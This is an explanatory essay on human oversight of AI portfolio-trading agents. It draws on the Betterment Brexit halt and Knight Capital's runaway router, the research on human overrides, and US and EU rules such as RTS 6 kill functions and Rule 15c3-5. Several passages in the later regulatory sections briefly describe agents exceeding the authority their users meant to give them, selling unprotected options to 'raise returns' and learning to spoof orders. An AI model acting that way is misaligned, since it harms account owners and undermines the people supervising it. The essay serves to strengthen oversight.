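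Part of the answer is in that day's prices. The S&P 500 levels below come from HuffPost, Agrawal and Swamynathan's *Wall Street slides after shock Brexit vote* (2016), *Brexit pushes Wall Street lower, Fed futures rule out 2016 hike* (2016) and Reuters' *Worst Day in 10 Months as Wall Street Reacts to ‘Brexit’* (2016).

| Time on 24 June 2016 | S&P 500 | Change from the previous close |
|---|---|---|
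| 9:33 | 2,058 | −2.6% |
| 11:12 | 2,059 | −2.6% |
| 12:04 | 2,055 | −2.8% |
| Close | 2,037 | −3.6% |

The index barely moved between the first few minutes and noon. Someone who waited until noon to sell $100,000 of shares would have received under $200 less, and a buyer would have saved the same amount. The market fell a further 0.9% in the afternoon, so Kitces's worry that a client might miss a cheap purchase before a rebound did not come true that day.

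But the index is a poor test of the decision, because a price move during a halt helps either buyers or sellers at the other's expense, while a narrower gap between buying and selling prices helps both. A trader pays about half the gap, so if it was 0.5% at 10:00 and 0.02% at 11:45, waiting saved $240 on a $100,000 trade. If it was only 0.1% at 10:00, waiting saved $40. Betterment's spokesman gave no figures for these gaps, so the halt may have been worthwhile or pointless, though it clearly wasn't a disaster for clients.

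The day also shows how hard it is to choose a condition for restarting. The VIX volatility index jumped to 26.2 in the morning, dropped to 20.8 by 11:12 and closed at 25.8. A rule that allowed trading only when the VIX was below 22 would have let Betterment restart before noon and then stopped it again by the close.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Betterment's staff had all night to prepare, but staff at Knight Capital, an American broker, had minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what they did in that time. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

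Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 disconnected the counter, and nobody tested the function afterwards.

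The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server began sending orders nonstop when the market opened on 1 August. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and bets of about $3.15 billion against 74 others. It lost over $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on these warnings. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

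Senior staff at Knight noticed the holdings piling up when the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, so it couldn't block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

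The staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left Power Peg active on those servers too, so more customer orders set off the fault.

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. If losses had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million, whatever the cause of the fault. Disconnecting it was a serious step because the router handled at least 1% of all trading in American shares. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

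An owner should therefore stop a misbehaving agent first and diagnose it afterwards, and should not try to fix its prompt while it trades. Robinhood's customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect an agent at any time, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. But Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and a notification arrives only after the trade.

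### When overrides help and when they hurt

Human intervention is easy to justify when a system is broken, but it is much less clear that people improve results when they overrule a system that is working as designed.

Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager, ran a firm that offered the same stock-picking formula in two kinds of account. Clients could let the firm follow the formula or make some of their own choices from its top-ranked stocks (Greenblatt, *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, 2012). Over two years, the accounts that followed the formula gained 84.1%, those where clients chose gained 59.4%, and the S&P 500 gained 62.7% (GuruFocus, *Joel Greenblatt*, 2012). The clients who chose did worse partly because they avoided many of the stocks that later rose most.

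Greenblatt's firm sold the managed accounts. Clients chose their own type of account, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. LeCompte found that the managed accounts and two index funds had similar returns over 27 months, but clients could still lose out by departing from a formula with ordinary returns.

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, shares offer the best reward for their risk during recessions, which is when a typical client becomes more cautious and wants to sell. Clients who sell shares in a recession end up with a lower Sharpe ratio. The paper presents keeping the same weights throughout as a good compromise. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption about recessions, and it doesn't apply to a client who has lost a job and needs the money.

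In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), adding human analysts to a team of AI stock-pickers cut the best Sharpe ratio from 1.09 to 0.11. Each figure is the highest from several portfolio construction methods, and the two come from different methods, so the size of the gap is unreliable. The study also tested stock selection, which is a different task from responding to a crash.

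Evidence from the March 2020 crash comes mostly from managers' own accounts. Ian Hart ran a fund that followed a model's signals for moving between high-yield bonds and cash. The model signalled a full sale on 24 February. Hart told Portfolio Adviser that he sold only 40% because he was unwilling to turn a paper loss into a real one, and that this cost the fund money. His case shows that people can do harm by refusing to sell as well as by panicking.

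The Dutch pension manager APG had the opposite experience. Its head of quantitative strategies told Bloomberg that letting people override models had helped APG respond faster. Bloomberg's *After Quant Bust 2020 Comes a Reckoning for Stock Math Wizzes* (2020) also reports that quantitative funds holding large companies did worse than similar funds run by people, who adjusted more quickly as economies shut down. This compares different funds, so it doesn't show how the quantitative funds would have done if someone had overridden their models.

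Research outside finance helps explain why the results conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to avoid it afterwards, even when it still does better than a person. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites this work on "algorithm aversion" alongside studies that found people relying on algorithms too much. Aversion is likely in a crash, when an agent told to hold 60% in shares will show a large loss and its owner may disconnect it even though it followed its instructions.

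*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews this research and concludes that people are generally bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. But staff screening calls to a child-welfare hotline were more likely to overrule their software when it had made an error, according to a study cited in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022). That paper argues that human corrections can help when the forecast is poor or the person has important information that the software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers working with an algorithm, found suggestive evidence that the advisers' judgement improved students' results.

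Before overriding an agent, the person should write down a fact that the agent lacks, such as that the owner has lost her job or that the exchange has confirmed that the quoted prices are wrong. A 20% fall in share prices does not qualify, because the agent already has that information and its target allocation was supposed to allow for it.

The same test would have ruled out most overrides in autumn 2026. The S&P 500 fell 8.6% in the week to 20 November, ending 11.6% below its October record (Taggart, 2026, *Market Mayhem*). Urbahn (2026, *Ad-hoc*) estimated that trend-following funds had sold about $57 billion of shares over a month because their rules required it, and thought mood explained the latest selling more than economic news did.

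If the $100,000 portfolio had started at the October record, its shares would have dropped to about $53,000. With bond prices flat, its drawdown would have been 7% and its share allocation 57%. Those figures are within the 5-point band and below the 15% drawdown trigger, so neither limit would have stopped the agent, and the owner should not have intervened either. That autumn, no robo-adviser appears to have announced a halt like Betterment's. It is unclear what the owners of agent accounts did.

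### A procedure agreed beforehand

Betterment and Knight both had capable staff but no agreed rules. An owner or firm can write such rules in an afternoon. They should first name a person to be on duty whenever the agent trades, and a deputy who gets the alert if that person doesn't respond within, say, ten minutes. Either should be able to halt the agent alone, without having to prove that something is wrong.

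The next step is to decide what happens if neither answers. This should depend on what started the halt, as in these examples:

| Cause of the halt | If nobody answers | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A market fall, with the agent's holdings as expected | Stay halted until the next day, then let a simple 60/40 program rebalance | Gaps between buying and selling prices below twice their usual width for 30 minutes |
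| Unreliable data | Stay halted | Two independent sources agree, and the agent's records match the broker's |
| Orders that don't match the agent's instructions | Disconnect the agent, cancel its open orders and stay halted | Someone has found the cause, tested the repair and had a second person check it |

A simple rebalancing program keeps the portfolio from staying off its target allocation for months if someone misses a phone call after a market fall. The program doesn't rely on the language model's judgement, so it can run while the agent is still disconnected. A portfolio with borrowed money or sold options also needs the exemptions described earlier for orders that reduce risk.

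The check by a second person is a lesson from Knight, where the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. The order cap can also stay low for a while after a restart. If each of the first ten orders is capped at $1,000, a fault that survived the repair can spend at most $10,000 before someone checks again, which is the normal cap for a single order.

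Clients need to know about a halt when it starts. A useful notice covers what has stopped, whether clients can still trade by hand, what would end the halt and when the firm will next contact them. Betterment could have drafted most of this before the Brexit referendum, since the date was known in advance.

Letting clients trade by hand would also have answered much of the criticism. In a CFA Institute poll after the halt, 66% of the 644 readers who responded thought firms should never limit clients' trading without their permission, though they weren't a random sample of investors. A firm can avoid this dispute by halting its software but still letting clients trade. Vanguard's advisory service came close to this, as its advisers tried to calm worried clients but made the trade if a client insisted.

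Finally, a firm can rehearse the intervention by triggering a false alarm on a quiet day, telling the first person on the list not to answer, and timing how long it takes to confirm that orders have stopped. If that takes 20 minutes, the firm's hard limits have to withstand 20 minutes of bad orders. A household owner can disconnect the agent once and check whether its standing orders are cancelled or stay with the broker.

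Rehearsals can cause losses too. Over a weekend in October 2011, Knight practised disaster recovery, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It made a few narrow fixes, including a new line on the checklist for the next test, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A rehearsal should use a separate account with no real money, and end with a check that live systems are using live data again.

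### Events that nobody planned for

One objection is that no procedure foresees a real crisis, and 2020 provides good evidence for this. On 20 April the price of oil fell below zero, which trading algorithms could not predict, as Hedgeweek points out. Rigid risk controls forced many funds to sell at the height of the market fall, so they missed much of the rebound, according to BloombergQuint's *Hedge Fund Investors Ditch Misfiring Quant Trade Losing Billions*.

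These examples are stronger evidence against rules that force sales than against rules that halt trading. A forced sale is a bet that prices will keep falling, whereas a halt only requires detecting that something is outside its normal range. Software with no record of a negative oil price could treat one as a probable data error and stop trading. A person, who may have information the software lacks, could then confirm that the price was real.

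People also have trouble keeping to their own limits in a crisis, a problem that hard limits avoid. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) discusses a fund that ran into trouble with concentrated bets on AI made with borrowed money. It argues that in a fund run by human judgement, a cap on borrowing is a policy that someone has to respect under stress, often the person with the most to lose from admitting a mistake.

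The owner should keep the power to override the agent, but within limits that don't change during the crisis. The owner might let an override change the portfolio's allocation to shares by at most 10 percentage points, require a written reason and have the override expire at the next review. An override should never raise the caps on orders or borrowing. On the $85,000 portfolio, a 10-point cut means selling $8,500 of shares. That gives up about $2,800 if prices recover fully and saves $1,700 if they fall another 20%.

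Ten points would be too little in a lasting collapse, and the owner would have to wait for a proper review to go further. That drawback is tolerable for someone who chose a bearable allocation to begin with. Code can also track what the portfolio would have earned without each override. One crash is weak evidence of whether overrides help, but an owner who has lost money on four out of five should probably stop making them.

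## Who is responsible for supervising the agent

In the examples so far, the owner has set the limits, reviewed the agent and stepped in during a crash, but the law often assigns these jobs to someone else. The table shows roughly how American rules, EU rules and brokers' terms divide them.

| Arrangement | Sets limits | Reviews | Intervenes | Bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser runs an agent for clients | The adviser, based on the client's finances and aims | The adviser | The adviser | The client, unless the adviser broke its duties |
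| Customers connect their own agents to a broker | The customer, apart from the broker's checks on orders | The customer | The customer, though the broker can block orders | The customer |
| A firm trades its own money with an algorithm | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |

The middle row is the weak one, because it gives the most work to the person with the least time and expertise.

### Advisers and fiduciary duty

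An American investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in their best interests. It must disclose all material facts, take reasonable care not to mislead clients, and give only advice that suits their finances and goals. The same duty applies to a robo-adviser whose clients never speak to a person.

In February 2017, eight months after Betterment's halt, SEC staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet this duty. The law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted it in its *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The staff suggest telling clients that the algorithm might rebalance their accounts regardless of market conditions, or more often than they expect. They also suggest describing what might lead the firm to override the algorithm, such as to halt trading in stressed markets.

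A client who had read such a notice would at least have known that a halt like Betterment's was possible. But the guidance doesn't call for firms to disclose the exact trigger or the condition for restarting, and the lack of these details was CFA Institute's main complaint about Betterment. The guidance also allows staff to oversee the algorithm without monitoring each client's account, as long as the firm tells clients.

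The guidance on compliance is more useful than the guidance on disclosure, since a warning doesn't make the agent any safer. A binding rule already requires every registered adviser to have written compliance procedures, review them each year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The staff suggest that a robo-adviser's procedures cover:

- testing the code before use and periodically afterwards
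- telling clients about changes to the code that may materially affect their portfolios
- overseeing any outside company that develops, owns or manages the code

The last item matters most for an agent built on a commercial language model, because the provider may replace the model after the adviser has tested it.

Clients bear ordinary market losses, but an adviser that supervises badly may have to compensate them, as Two Sigma did after an employee allegedly altered its models.

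Regulators in Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong issued similar guidance before language-model agents existed. In its 2016 guidance on digital advice, Australia's regulator expects a firm to have someone who understands its algorithms, and to suspend the advice if it finds an error in them. Under Singapore's 2018 guidelines, the board and senior management are responsible for overseeing the algorithms. Hong Kong's regulator, under guidelines in force since 2019, expects firms to supervise and test their algorithms and to explain automatic rebalancing to clients.

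### Trading firms and the kill function

The EU's rules for trading firms are much more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, binds investment firms that use algorithms to trade, whether for themselves or for clients. It covers limits, review and intervention.

Before a firm uses an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. Once the algorithm is running, automatic controls must block orders with an unusual price or size. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must disable the algorithm until a designated employee turns it back on.

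A throttle that stopped Knight Capital's faulty router after 1,000 trades per customer order would have limited it to 212,000 trades, instead of the more than 4 million it made.

RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of the algorithm to monitor it in real time, along with risk staff who don't report to that trader. Alerts must reach them within five seconds. They must respond "as soon as possible", but the rule sets no fixed deadline.

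For emergencies, the firm needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all exchanges. It works like a halt that also cancels open orders. It doesn't sell anything, so a firm in Knight's position would still have to deal with the shares it had already bought.

Each year the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. It must also write a validation report, which senior management has to approve.

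These duties cover more portfolio agents than a firm might expect. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, lists automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio as an example of algorithmic trading. If the software chooses the timing, price or quantity of the trades, RTS 6 applies even when an employee approves each one.

A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier is still fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that edits its own instructions creates the same problem, as described earlier.

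The briefing, which isn't binding, reflects what supervisors found when they examined firms' order controls after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had controls, but their quality varied. According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA now expects both hard and soft blocks. It also expects firms setting the thresholds to consider whether the trading signals come from a technology that can give different answers to the same question.

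### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The financial uses on its high-risk list are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Macfarlanes points out that trading is not currently on the list, which is subject to annual review. The Act therefore does not require human oversight of an agent that manages a portfolio, though its lighter transparency requirements may still apply. The duty to supervise the agent comes from financial rules such as RTS 6.

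The conference paper *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems may be better than the existing rules on algorithmic trading. They seem unlikely to improve on a five-second alert or a kill function. But the Act puts duties on the company that provides the AI system, whereas RTS 6 puts them all on the trading firm, which can switch off a faulty language model but can't repair it.

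### What an American broker must check

In the United States, the main legal protection against a runaway order is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The broker's controls must block an order before it goes out if it would take the customer over a preset credit limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate.

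The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires a broker's risk controls to be under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. An agent or its owner therefore can't loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. According to SEC staff in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers orders generated by a computer as well as those typed by a person.

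The rule would probably stop an agent that tried to buy $5 million of shares with $5,000. It does much less to prevent bad trades of ordinary size, because the financial checks exist to limit the broker's exposure, and a customer who pays in cash creates very little. Suppose an agent with $5,000 buys and sells shares 20 times and loses 1% each time. The customer loses about $910, but no order is larger than the account or requires credit.

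The rule may not cover the customer's own broker, because it doesn't apply to a broker that sends its orders only through another broker. The second broker then sets one credit limit for the whole first broker instead of one for each customer. The second broker must still check the size of individual orders, but a check loose enough for a whole brokerage's business could easily miss a $5,000 mistake.

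A rule also helps only if firms follow it. Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight in 2012, and the SEC found that the firm had broken it.

The EU is stricter about clients who send orders to an exchange under a firm's trading code. The firm has to apply its own order controls and real-time monitoring to those orders. According to ESMA, the firm providing access is solely responsible for compliance if the client isn't a regulated investment firm. But people who use an ordinary brokerage app don't usually have this kind of access, so these duties may not cover their agents.

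### What customers agree to

Brokers' terms fill the gap by making the customer responsible. The table draws on the comparison in Finder's *What happens to your money*.

| Service | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, with a connected agent | All risk from the agent's trades, with no supervision or audit of the agent by Robinhood |
| Public | Sole responsibility for judging whether a strategy is suitable and for checking instructions before activation |
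| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of departing from the strategy's rules |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading, based on output that may be wrong or incomplete |
| Coinbase Advisor | Full responsibility for trading, although the service is registered as a fiduciary |

Coinbase Advisor, in the last row, is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser, so it owes its customers a fiduciary duty even though its terms make them responsible for their trades.

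Insurance doesn't cover an agent's mistakes either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when an American broker fails, replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets. It doesn't cover losses from falling prices or bad advice, so a customer whose agent buys the wrong stock can't claim from it.

According to a law firm's analysis published on LexBlog, Robinhood's disclosures treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and require the customer to review account activity, monitor positions and make sure the agent is working as intended. The firm also notes that these terms don't settle what regulators might require of Robinhood. A contract can determine whether the broker or the customer pays for a bad trade, but not whether the broker should have been supervising the agent.

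### Whether a retail customer can do the reviewing

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* allows the company's built-in agent to run automated tasks as often as every minute and place one or more trades each time. The agreement covers employees who tested the agent before release, so the public terms may differ. American share markets are open for 390 minutes a day. If the agent placed one trade a minute, a customer who spent two minutes reviewing each would need 13 hours to review a day's trades.

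Most agents probably trade far less than that, but careful review is still poor value for a small account. An hour of review a month, valued at $20, would cost $240 a year. That is 19% of the $1,250 in an average Robinhood agent account, and more than any improvement in the agent's decisions could plausibly earn back.

The customer may have no log of what the agent read before each trade. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. The comparison could reveal a misread instruction, but not a bad investment idea that the agent carried out correctly.

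Under the employee agreement, pausing the agent doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received, whereas an EU trading firm's kill function must be able to cancel orders already submitted.

Retail customers can still do some supervision well. They can decide how much money to put at risk and compare the agent's holdings with their target allocation once a month, which takes a few minutes. This is adequate for a $1,250 experiment but not for retirement savings, because it leaves out most of the review that would catch a slow fault. Customers with that much at stake would be better off with an adviser who has a legal duty to do that review.

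### What American regulators have said

FINRA says its rules already apply. In *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, it describes those rules as technologically neutral and reminds brokers that they need a supervisory system suited to their business. It also warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace.

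The report suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. These suggestions concern agents that firms use or develop themselves. They don't cover a broker's duties to a customer who connects an outside agent. FINRA asks firms for feedback in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* to inform future guidance, so its position may develop.

On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agent trading (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required any limits on funding, positions or order size, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether a broker has fewer obligations when a customer chooses an outside agent. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest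 in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported no public reply as of 13 August, and none appears to have followed. The post notes that this silence isn't unusual, since the signatories were in the minority and could not compel an answer. The SEC also does not appear to have proposed a rule on agent trading.

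In a speech in May, before the letter, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, came closest to an answer when he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He called it a mistake to treat AI as needing an entirely new set of rules.

As elmerdata.ai argues, that principle settles the easy case, in which a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. It leaves unclear who deployed an agent when one company made the model, another provided the account and the customer connected them.

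Responsibility is disputed even in the easy case. Robinhood has offered a built-in agent since September, which looks very much like a tool that the company deploys. Yet the company's employee agreement says the agent gives no investment advice and the user is responsible for every trade. If Atkins's principle applies to retail customers, Robinhood should have some responsibility for how this agent behaves.

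### Whether new rules are needed

The case for relying on existing duties is strongest for advisers and trading firms. Their obligations don't depend on the technology, so an adviser can't excuse an unsuitable portfolio by blaming a language model. Detailed rules would also go out of date quickly. At a meeting of American regulators and financial firms in March, participants asked for flexible principles, according to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026). But some also wanted regulators to update their expectations for human oversight of agents, which suggests firms aren't sure what the existing duties require.

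Another reason for doubt is that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw (2026) in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, issued its final guidance in October. It recommends that firms define the specific conditions under which an agent must ask for human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). It also recommends closer supervision for uses that are riskier, more autonomous or harder to explain. The board dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This seems right, since an agent told to "raise returns" might sell unprotected options,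 which a manager can usually assume a new employee wouldn't do.

The case for new rules is much stronger for customers who connect their own agents. Fiduciary duty doesn't help them unless someone counts as their adviser, and LexBlog expects the SEC to decide who does case by case, with litigation that could last for years. Rule 15c3-5 mainly protects the broker and the market. That leaves customers to supervise their agents, but only the broker can enforce a hard limit on orders regardless of what the agent does.

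American law bans spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. An agent might learn to spoof without anyone intending it, and it is unclear whom regulators could then hold liable. Robinhood's employee agreement makes the user responsible for manipulative trading "regardless of whether you intended it", but few retail customers would recognise spoofing in a list of orders.

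Individual customers also can't prevent the herding that worries the Bank of England, because each sees only one account, while a broker can see when thousands of agents are selling the same stock.

A narrow rule could deal with most of this without a new regime for AI. It could require any broker that accepts agents to offer a cap on each order and on daily losses, provide a stop button that also cancels open orders, and keep a record of each agent's orders and approvals. The cost should be modest, because Coinbase already offers caps on trade size and EU trading firms already must have a kill function. Customers would still bear the losses from investments they chose, but a broker whose order cap failed would have to pay for the excess.
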